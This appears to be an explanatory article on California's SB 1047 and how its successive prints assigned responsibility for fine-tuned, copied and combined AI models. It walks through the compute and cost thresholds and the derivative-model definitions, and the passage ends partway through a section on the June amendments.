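# Responsibility for fine-tuned and modified models in California's SB 1047

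## How SB 1047 worked and why modified models posed a problem

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill dealt with rare and very large harms, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It did not cover bias, privacy or copyright.

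People outside the company that made an AI model often copy it, train it further, remove its safeguards or build it into products, so harm may come from a version the company never saw. Between February and August 2024, Wiener and the committees that amended his bill gave several different answers about who should be responsible for such harm.

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it from outside the legislature and worked on it with its author. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI. The staff analysis for the first hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024),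 already listed the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents.

### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

An AI model of the kind at issue is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs text through the model, measures how far the model's prediction is from the actual text, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text. The developer ends up with a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the original machines.

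This work consists of additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers. Each step is a FLOP, and the total over a training run is the usual measure of how much computing, or "compute", went into a model. SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that peak speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the peak.

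Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. It changes the model's weights but usually takes far less data and compute than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests until it stops refusing them. Other changes don't alter the weights. A user can connect a model to a web browser or a database, switch off a filter that screens its answers, or make it one component of a larger program. The bill used the term "post-training modification" for all of these changes, including fine-tuning.

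How much the original company can do about such changes depends on how it offers the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Some also sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer's version still runs on machines the company controls. When a company releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them privately, fine-tune them and share the result. The company does not see what people do with their copies and cannot take them back.

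### The duties and the penalties

The bill's duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". Under the final text, the enrolled print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and, by the developer's reasonable estimate, that compute would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

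Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and unsafe modification, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with post-training modifications, and state when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

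The developer had further duties before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. The developer had to take reasonable care over safeguards and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

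The developer's obligations continued after release. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million; for a billion-dollar training run, they would be ten times as much. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.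 The bill voided any contract term that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's product, so an original developer could not use a licence to transfer its responsibility to users.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, barred retaliation against employees who reported violations, and called for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster named CalCompute.

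The spring drafts worked somewhat differently. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could be used for one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the remaining duties. In April the determination became an optional "limited duty exemption". In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it through amendments attached to its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence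 Models Act* (2024). The early drafts also created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In mid-July, the law firm Orrick (2024) still described certificates submitted to the division under penalty of perjury. The August amendments dropped the division and had developers submit their statements to the Attorney General.

### Who answers for a changed model

Suppose a company trains a covered model, finds in its tests that the model refuses to help with weapons, and publishes the weights. A chemistry start-up fine-tunes a copy on research papers and publishes that version too. A stranger downloads the start-up's version, removes the remaining refusals and uses it to plan an attack. For nearly every duty in the bill, the state then has to determine who was responsible. It must decide who should have tested the version that did the harm, who should report the incident and, if it wants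 a penalty tied to training cost, whose training to count.

There are good reasons to hold the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model. It chose the training data, ran the tests, and probably has more staff and compute for further testing than anyone who modifies the model later. Much of any dangerous ability the model has may well have come from the original training run. The developer can also test likely modifications in advance, for instance by paying experts to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks. Both the introduced bill and the final text required developers to plan for modifications in their tests. The introduced bill went further by counting a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

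The modifier made the last change and is the only party sure to know what it was. An original developer can test for the modifications it thinks of, but it cannot test a version that someone later makes with data the developer has never seen. Modifiers also vary widely, from a student who spends an afternoon on one rented chip to a rival laboratory that spends tens of millions of dollars and ends up with a model that has little in common with the original.

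The problem is harder when the original developer doesn't control the modified copies. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or switch off a customer's version. Once it publishes the weights, it still knows the model best, but the only decision it fully controlled was whether to publish them. A duty to shut a model down has no practical effect on copies on other people's computers.

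A legislature can hold the original developer responsible for every version of its model, including those changed by others, or hold modifiers responsible for whatever they alter, however slightly. It can also set a threshold, so that the original developer is responsible for lightly changed copies and the modifier for heavily changed ones. The drafters of SB 1047 first based this threshold on fine-tuning compute as a share of the original compute, then on a fixed amount of compute, and then on a fixed amount of compute combined with a sum of money.

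### The twelve printed versions

The California legislature reprints a bill's full text each time it amends the bill. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, lists SB 1047's twelve prints and its votes. Three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in early July and 11–3 on 15 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's amendments, and approved them 30 to 9 the next day. The bill reached the governor on 9 September.

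The definition of a derivative model stayed as Wiener had introduced it through all six Senate prints. The California Legislature's 8 April print, which marks changes from the March text, shows none in the definition, and the 16 April print shows none either. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) records another amendment on 30 April, but the definition read the same on 16 May as on 16 April. The first substantive change appeared in the California Legislature's 5 June print, after the bill had crossed to the Assembly.

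In July, the law firm Foley (2024) still described the fine-tuning threshold as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with no dollar amount. The 22 August print includes the $10 million condition but does not mark it as new, so the condition was added in the 19 August print.

| Print (2024) | What it did to the rules on derivatives |
|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | Defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, or a model combined with other software; placed the main duties on the developer of the original |
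| 20 March | Definition unchanged; reworded "fine tuning" slightly |
| 8 April | Definition unchanged |
| 16 April | Definition unchanged; required test plans to consider whether a covered model could itself be used to modify models or create new ones |
| 30 April | No lasting change to the definition |
| 16 May | Definition still as in February |
| 5 June | Excluded from "derivative model" any model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute |
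| 20 June | Replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed line of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, made a modifier who reached it a developer, and introduced the term "covered model derivative" |
| 3 July | Fine-tuning line unchanged |
| 19 August | Added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million |
| 22 August | Fine-tuning definitions unchanged |
| 3 September, enrolled | Fine-tuning definitions unchanged |

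## February to May 2024: the original developer answers for every derivative

For its first four months, SB 1047 made the company that trained a model from scratch responsible for the versions other people made from it. This responsibility followed from two broad definitions and a phrase repeated in the list of duties, not from any single clause. The duties fell on the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model".

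### What the definitions covered

The California Legislature's introduced text defined a derivative model as one "that is a derivative of another artificial intelligence model", such as a modified or unmodified copy, or a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only a model that was "entirely independently trained". An exact copy was therefore a derivative, as was a copy that someone had fine-tuned for an afternoon or that another laboratory had retrained for months. The word "entirely" made it hard to argue that a model that started from someone else's weights was excluded.

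The bill defined a developer as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. It excluded end-users, computing clusters, two kinds of technical platform, and "an application developer using sourced models", a phrase it did not define. A firm that built a contract-drafting product on someone else's model probably qualified for that last exclusion, but a laboratory that fine-tuned a model and published the new weights without an application probably did not, because it had created and owned a model.

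The California Legislature's 8 April print left this definition unchanged too, and it read the same through May.

So a modifier could well be a developer, and the bill itself referred to "developers of derivative models". The wording of the duties spared modifiers, even though their versions could also be covered models. In the spring drafts, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if it could be expected to perform about as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. The bill had no dollar minimum until June. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model would normally have met this test, since most of its training was the original training.

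### Duties over other people's versions

The developer's duties began before training. If it could not make a positive safety determination, it had to write a safety and security protocol, which the bill defined partly as a means of managing the risks of "enabling or potentially enabling the creation of derivative models". The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or enable anyone else to produce a derivative with one. Alternatively, it could give reasonable assurance that the developer's safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from such a capability.

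As written, the bill barred the developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would cause critical harm with it or with a derivative, even one fine-tuned by an unrelated party.

The early bill counted a model's abilities even if only expert fine-tuning brought them out, so the protocol's tests had to include such fine-tuning. A developer could not pass by showing that its model refused dangerous requests. If experts could train the refusals away and the model then gave real help with a weapon, the original model had a hazardous capability under the bill.

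Before releasing a model for which it had no determination, the developer of the "nonderivative version" had four further obligations that concerned derivatives:

- to put reasonable safeguards in place against an individual using the hazardous capabilities of the model, or of a derivative, to cause a critical harm
- to put reasonable safeguards in place against an individual using the model to create a derivative that then caused one
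- to provide "reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models" with the same aim
- to hold back the release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, whether from the model or from a derivative based on it.

Because the bill repeatedly used the word "reasonable" to qualify the original developer's duties, a catastrophe caused by a derivative would not by itself have proved a violation. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's safeguards or its decision to release fell short. The bill did not explain what would count as a reasonable requirement for modifiers. A company that sold access through its own servers could enforce its conditions by closing accounts, while a publisher of weights could only write a licence, which anyone planning an attack would ignore. This difference led to much of the later dispute over whether the bill allowed open release.

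The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers within the custody, control or possession of "a person". The drafters most likely meant the developer's own machines, but "a person" could be anybody. In their April analysis, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the requirement as a "kill switch" that covered all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices, with no limit to machines the developer controlled. No publisher of open weights could meet that standard if it were taken literally. The June version of the bill replaced "a person" with the developer of the nonderivative model or the operator of a computing cluster.

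Under the early text, a court would have looked almost entirely at the original developer's conduct. The planned Frontier Model Division was to draft model jury instructions, and the bill listed five factors for it to consider, none of which covered a modifier's conduct. They concerned the quality of the developer's own protocol, safeguards and investigation, and whether the developer had followed them. The bill also at first made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, so the state could collect the whole sum from whichever one could pay. The 16 April version removed that rule but kept joint liability for affiliated companies that had arranged their corporate structure to avoid responsibility.

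Someone who fine-tuned a model recklessly could still face a negligence suit. The bill's duties came on top of existing law, and California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

A few of the bill's duties also applied to modifiers, probably by accident. Most obligations applied only to nonderivative models, but others applied to any "developer of a covered model", including duties to re-evaluate safeguards periodically, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and publish a uniform price schedule for commercial access. A start-up that fine-tuned a covered model and sold access to it could have come under all three. Supporters who told modifiers that they had no obligations described the bill's design correctly, but some of its text contradicted them. The California Legislature's 5 June print limited the first two duties to developers of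 nonderivative models and left the price schedule unchanged.

### The limited duty exemption

An original developer could avoid most of these obligations by making the positive safety determination or, from 16 April, by claiming the optional limited duty exemption that replaced it. Derivative models were eligible for neither, but their makers had little need for an exemption because most of the duties did not apply to them.

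A developer could qualify for the exemption in two ways. Before training, it could qualify if the planned model would be weaker on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that either already had an exemption or was too small to be covered and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. From the spring amendments on, the planned model also could not have greater general capability than that other model. After training, a developer could run the tests in its protocol and qualify on the results. The Judiciary Committee's staff expected most developers to be unable to qualify before training, so developers would usually have adopted the safeguards first and applied for the exemption afterwards.

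To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities after allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. The bill defined those modifications to include "initiating additional training" and set no upper limit. The developer therefore had to forecast the capabilities of models that did not yet exist. If the forecast was good, everyone who built on the model benefited, because the original developer no longer had to supply safeguards or requirements for derivatives.

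Two provisions reduced the consequences of a wrong forecast. An exemption was unreasonable only if the developer had ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. The bill treated a risk as foreseeable if, by the time of release, the developer of a comparable model, a federal standards body, the Frontier Model Division or certain other testing organisations had identified it. A later amendment also protected developers who made an error in good faith, provided they reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they complied. This protection was of little use for derivatives, because the deadline ran from the end of training and a dangerous modification might appear a year after release.

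### Why the drafters put the duties there

Wiener's stated reasons concerned the size of models. In the statement that the committee's staff printed, he argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute and that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP. He said nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without testing them, and he wanted developers of "the largest and most powerful AI models" to take basic precautions. The staff added that only a handful of organisations could reach the threshold, and that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised the White House that they would test their models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

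On that view, it made sense for the original developer to do the work. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a thousand others each fine-tune it with 10^22, a ten-thousandth of the original compute. If all of them had to write protocols and certify compliance, they would mostly repeat tests of abilities that came from the original training run, and few could afford to do it well. Freeing modifiers from the main duties also served an aim stated in the bill's opening findings, that AI innovation should stay accessible to academic researchers and start-ups as well as large companies.

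Holding original developers responsible for derivatives also gave them a reason to consider the risks of modification before release, when they could still reduce them. If their responsibility had ended once someone else modified the model, a company would have been able to escape it by releasing a model whose safeguards were quick and easy to remove.

The trade group Chamber of Progress objected in its letter to the committee that developers would have to guard against harms not only from the model but from "subsequent third parties who make use of the model". The committee's staff replied that industry leaders and prominent researchers had publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI. That was a fair answer to the group's other charge, that the threats were imaginary, but it did not address how far one company should be responsible for another's work.

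### Ten times the training

The argument for holding the original developer responsible depends on that developer having done most of the work. The bill's early text had no provision for derivatives where someone else had done most of it, and by May even commentators who broadly supported the bill were pointing this out.

Suppose one company trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP, tests it carefully and publishes the weights. A second company downloads them and trains the model further, using about 10^27 FLOP, ten times the original amount. The resulting model may have abilities that no test of the original could have revealed. It still counts as a modified copy because nobody trained it "entirely independently", so the first company remains the developer of the nonderivative version. The second company has none of the main duties, even though it did about 91 percent of the training.

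The penalty for a first violation could have been up to 10 percent of the non-labour cost of developing the covered model. If the first company had spent $100 million and the second $1 billion, the natural reading is that the state could have sought at most $10 million, from the first company. If the second company had been responsible for its own model, the maximum would have been about $100 million.

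The first company had some defences. It owed only reasonable safeguards, and a court might well have found it unreasonable to expect tests that simulate a training run ten times the size of the original. But the company had to decide whether to publish without knowing how a court would rule.

The same wording gave the second company a way to avoid the bill. A laboratory planning a 10^27 FLOP run from scratch would have to consider a safety determination, write a protocol, build a shutdown capability and test the result. If it started from someone else's published weights instead, it could call its model a derivative and skip all of that. It could do this even if the published model had been trained on only 10^25 FLOP, which would reduce the compute the laboratory needed by at most about 1 percent.

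Under this version, it is unclear whether anyone would have been responsible. The starting model, at 10^25 FLOP, was probably too small to be covered, so its developer had no duties when training and releasing it. The release duties fell on the developer of "the nonderivative version of the covered model". A court could have applied those words to the developer of the small model, which would be harsh, or to nobody, which would defeat the bill's purpose. The only clear obligation would have been the computing cluster operator's duty to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

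Critics argued that if a model remained a derivative after unlimited additional training, a dangerous model could count as a derivative of any open-weight model, however harmless. One commentator suggested that even publishing untrained weights might create responsibility. The bill's supporters thought regulators and courts would reject such results. That seems likely in the more absurd cases, but it is less clear that they would have ruled against a laboratory that had started from a useful 10^25 FLOP model. The literal text supported the laboratory, and a company facing penalties could fairly argue that the legislature had chosen the word "entirely".

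### Proposals for a 25 percent line

In the spring, one of the bill's supporters suggested amending it so that a model would no longer count as a derivative after a certain amount of additional training. Another supporter, citing the first one's discussion of the problem, then proposed a variant. Both set the threshold at 25 percent but measured it differently.

The earlier proposal would have ended derivative status once the additional training used 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The new developer would then take on all the duties of a covered model's developer, and the old one would be free of responsibility for that version. Its author had also floated 10 and 50 percent, so the exact number was a matter of judgement. The fixed limit mattered only for very large originals:

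| Original training | 25 percent of it | Where responsibility would move |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

Without the fixed limit, someone who modified a 10^27 FLOP model could have used more than twice the bill's computing threshold for a covered model and still had none of the main duties.

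The later proposal had no fixed limit but added a cost test, because compute is not the only way to make a model more capable. A model would stop being a derivative if the modifier used more than 25 percent additional compute or spent more than 25 percent of the original cost on improving it. For example, if the original cost $100 million, a modifier might pay experts $30 million to write training examples and then need only $1 million of compute to train on them. The added compute could be only 1 percent, which would leave the original developer responsible under a compute test alone, but the spending would be 31 percent of the original cost, so responsibility would move to the modifier. The author conceded that regulators might find such spending too hard to track.

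The same proposal addressed the forecasting problem in the exemption. If a model stopped being a derivative at 25 percent, developers could also be required to test only for modifications up to that threshold. The author also suggested a time limit, so that developers would have to consider either only known techniques or also those invented within the next two years. He would accept a testing limit as low as 2 percent if politics required it. He expected that in most cases a developer able to rule out danger at 2 percent could also rule it out at 25 percent.

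Either line would have dealt with the second company in the example above, whose additional training came to about 1,000 percent of the original. Neither would have relieved a developer whose model became dangerous after an inexpensive modification, and neither was meant to. One critic had compared the bill to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something terrible in them. He imagined a developer that left chemistry out of its training data, only for someone else to fine-tune the model on weapons manuals. The reply was that the original model is something like a blank book if the fine-tuning costs about as much as the original training. But if the fine-tuning costs almost nothing, the original developer has supplied nearly everything the attacker needed and ought to have tested for that danger. It also matters whether the fine-tuned model helps more than the manuals would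 on their own, and the bill did include a test of whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model.

A harder objection concerned combined models. One developer might release a safe model, another might release an unsafe one, and a third person might cheaply join the two. The result would be a derivative of the safe model as well, because the bill counted a combination with other software as a derivative. A limit on fine-tuning would not help the first developer, because the combination involved no fine-tuning. The suggested remedy was to change the comparison in the definition of hazardous capability, so that a model counted as hazardous only if it made a harm significantly easier to cause than models already known to be safe did. The developer of the safe model would then not be at fault merely because an attacker chose that model over another safe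 one.

On 5 June, the Assembly's first printed version of the bill included the 25 percent figure for compute only, without the fixed limit or the cost test.

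## June 2024: heavy fine-tuning makes the modifier responsible

Wiener's amendments of 5 June were the first to limit the original developer's responsibility. If someone else fine-tuned its model with more than 25 percent of the original training compute, the result no longer counted as a derivative. On 18 June the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and gave anyone who reached it the full duties of a developer.

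### The 25 percent rule

The California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill kept the broad definition of a derivative model but made an exception for heavily fine-tuned models, including those combined with other software. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP remained responsible for a modified version unless the modifier used more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it.

The same version of the bill added the $100 million minimum for covered models and dropped the alternative test based on expected performance. According to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the government-relations firm MultiState, Wiener described the amended bill as focused on "well-resourced developers" of the largest models.

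In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, disliked the $100 million minimum but called the 25 percent rule "The Big Fix", having suggested something close to it himself. He reasoned that below that threshold the original developer had done most of the work and should still bear the consequences. That reasoning would also support a much higher threshold, because a modifier who adds 25 percent to the original training has done only a fifth of the total. Mowshowitz was open to a different number. He objected to letting any fine-tuning end the original developer's responsibility, because a developer could then add safeguards that were trivial to undo and bear no responsibility once someone had undone them.

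He also wanted the bill to make clear that "fine tuning" included further training of the large-scale, general kind used to create a model. The definition covered any adjustment of the weights with new data after the model had "finished its initial training". That probably included a second large training run, but a company that resumed an unfinished run or trained again on the old data might have argued that the definition didn't apply.

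Modifiers could not work out 25 percent of the original training compute without knowing that figure. The print therefore required the original developer, if it gave others access to the model in a form they could fine-tune, to give them enough information to tell whether they had passed the threshold. Mowshowitz took this to mean publishing the number of FLOP used in training, which modifiers would divide by four. A developer could perhaps have published only the threshold, but anyone could have multiplied it by four to recover the training figure.

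The disclosure duty applied only to covered models without a limited duty exemption, so someone who built on an exempt model was subject to the same 25 percent rule but had no right to the number needed to apply it.

### Was the modified model covered?

Losing derivative status did not by itself give the modifier any duties. The main duties applied to the developer of a covered model that was not a derivative. Under the California Legislature's 5 June print, a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute would have cost more than $100 million. The print did not specify whether the compute used to train the original model counted towards the modified model's total.

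If only the modifier's own compute counted, some models would have had no responsible developer. For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the 25 percent threshold was 3 × 10^25. A modifier who added 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded it and released the original developer from responsibility. But the modifier would not have had a covered model, because 4 × 10^25 is less than 10^26. The same was true of any modification of that original using between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. This problem would have disappeared only for originals of 4 × 10^26 FLOP or more, where 25 percent is at least 10^26.

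Counting both runs seems more natural, since the definition was about how much training a model had received, not who had paid for it. On that reading, a heavily modified version of a covered model would usually have been covered too.

The cost test could still have caused problems, because developers had to use compute prices from the time of training, and those prices were falling. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. If an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP cost $110 million and prices then halved, a modifier who added 4 × 10^25 FLOP could have priced the total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at about $73 million and argued that the new model was not covered.

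The bill also still had its old definition of a developer, which excluded "an application developer using sourced models". A firm that fine-tuned far beyond 25 percent and sold the result inside an application could have tried to claim this exclusion.

### The fixed threshold and the new definitions

The text that replaced these provisions appears at the end of *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing, according to the transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she wanted a bill that people could understand and follow. The vice chair, Joe Patterson, said he had not had time to hear from the people affected by such a large rewrite, and he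 did not vote.

Under the amended text, which the legislature printed on 20 June, a model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, as before, or if it was made by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model. The fine-tuning test had no minimum cost. This settled whose compute counted, at least for models built on covered ones.

"Covered model derivative" replaced "derivative model" and meant any of these:

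- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP
- a copy combined with other software.

The bill now defined a developer as a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", by using enough compute either to train a model or to fine-tune an existing covered model. The duties no longer depended on whether a model was "nonderivative". Each developer was responsible for its covered model and for that model's derivatives.

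A modifier that planned to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more on a covered model needed a safety and security protocol and a shutdown capability before starting. It had to assess the new model before using or releasing it, and then certify compliance every year. If other people made light changes to the new model, the modifier was also responsible for those versions. A modifier below that threshold was not a developer and had none of these duties. It also no longer had the obligations, such as publishing a price schedule, that the spring drafts had probably placed on light modifiers by accident.

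The new terms closed the most obvious loophole in the spring text, which was that a laboratory could add a very large amount of training to a small open-weight model and call the result a derivative. Now only copies of covered models could be derivatives. If a laboratory added 10^27 FLOP of training to a model originally trained with 10^25 FLOP, the result would count as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the laboratory would be its developer.

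Some of the drafting was imprecise. A model fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP was both a new covered model and a derivative of the old one. The category for copies combined with other software had no compute limit, although the 5 June exception had expressly included such combinations. So someone could have argued that a heavily fine-tuned copy became the original developer's responsibility again once the modifier attached it to a search tool. A court would probably have rejected that argument, given the separate limit on fine-tuning.

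The original developer still had to consider fine-tuning above the threshold. Its protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning of any size, and how they addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model. But the developer had to provide assurance of safety only for its own model and that model's derivatives, which did not include versions fine-tuned above the threshold.

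### How the two rules compare

The two rules give the same answer for an original trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For larger models they diverge quickly.

| Original training (FLOP) | Line under the 25 percent rule (FLOP) | Fixed line of 3 × 10^25 as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 30 percent |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 25 percent |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 7.5 percent |
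| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 percent |
| 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.3 percent |

For the smallest covered models, the fixed line let modifiers do slightly more training before they became responsible. Above 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, they became responsible sooner, and the larger the original model, the smaller the share of total training that made them responsible. A modifier who reached the line on a 10^27 FLOP model would have done just under 3 percent of the total training but been responsible for the whole model, including abilities that came from the other 97 percent. The June text gave the modifier no right to see the original developer's protocol, which went to the Frontier Model Division.

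The fixed threshold is therefore hard to defend on the ground that responsibility should follow whoever did most of the work, but easier to defend as a test of resources. By Clark's estimates, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost roughly $21 million to $33 million, so no student or small start-up would have crossed the threshold by accident.

Testimony at the hearing gives a rough idea of the testing burden. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and takes no position on legislation, said that such testing took weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions, as CalMatters recorded. He said this would be a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. A $3 million test would be 3 percent of that run, but about 14 percent of a $21 million fine-tuning job. A company that could fund such a job could probably afford the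 test, though it would notice the cost.

Wiener told the committee that the bill was about models that cost at least $100 million to train. That accurately described the original models but not everyone who could have duties, since a modifier could become a developer by spending about a quarter of that sum.

The fixed line was also more practical, because a modifier could check its position by counting its own FLOP, and the original developer did not have to reveal how much compute it had used. Companies often keep that number secret, and the committee's staff had to rely on leaked figures to describe the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Under a 25 percent line, an original developer could also have lowered the line by understating its training compute, which would have shifted responsibility onto others. The June amendments therefore deleted the disclosure duty that had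 been in the bill since 5 June.

The fixed line applied only to fine-tuning of a covered model, so a modifier still had to know whether training the original had taken more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. For the best-known models, that would usually have been easy to guess. A modifier might also have needed to know about earlier fine-tuning. If one company fine-tuned a covered model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another then used 2 × 10^25 more, the June text did not specify whether to add the two amounts together. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener later resolved this by requiring one person to do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning.

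### The copying loophole and the old definition of a developer

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained most of the amendments as fixes for problems in the bill. One amendment dealt with unmodified copies, which the bill counted as derivative models and exempted from most of its requirements. The definition didn't require the copy to belong to someone else, so the committee pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged onto different hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt.

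Taken literally, this would have exempted almost every commercial model, because companies usually copy a model's weights onto other servers to serve customers. But the loophole was probably narrower than the committee suggested. The duties to secure the model and write a protocol applied before training, when there was nothing to copy. The release duties fell on the developer of "the nonderivative version" and required it to consider derivatives. A company that copied its own model was still that developer. The literal argument might have worked against some other provisions, and a company facing a large penalty would have had good reason to try it. Making developers responsible for covered models and their derivatives together removed the argument with little downside.

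The staff found a similar weakness in the definition of a developer. The old text covered owners as well as creators, but it excluded computing clusters, among others. The staff asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. It probably would not, since a cluster is a set of machines and OpenAI is a company. But the example shows the problem with excluding people by role, because one company can have several roles at once. The exclusion for application developers was a greater danger for modified models, because many companies both fine-tune a model and sell an application built on it.

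Under the new definition, a developer was anyone who had done enough training, regardless of who owned the model. The staff said they aimed to focus on people "in the position to comply with the bill's requirements", and the party that runs the training is the one that can write a protocol beforehand. But by dropping ownership, the committee may have opened a smaller gap, because a company that bought a finished model and had no part in training it was not a developer on the face of the text.

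### Thirteen trillion tokens and two hundred thousand

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that, under the new threshold, the original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of its model for any fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original compute. They added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

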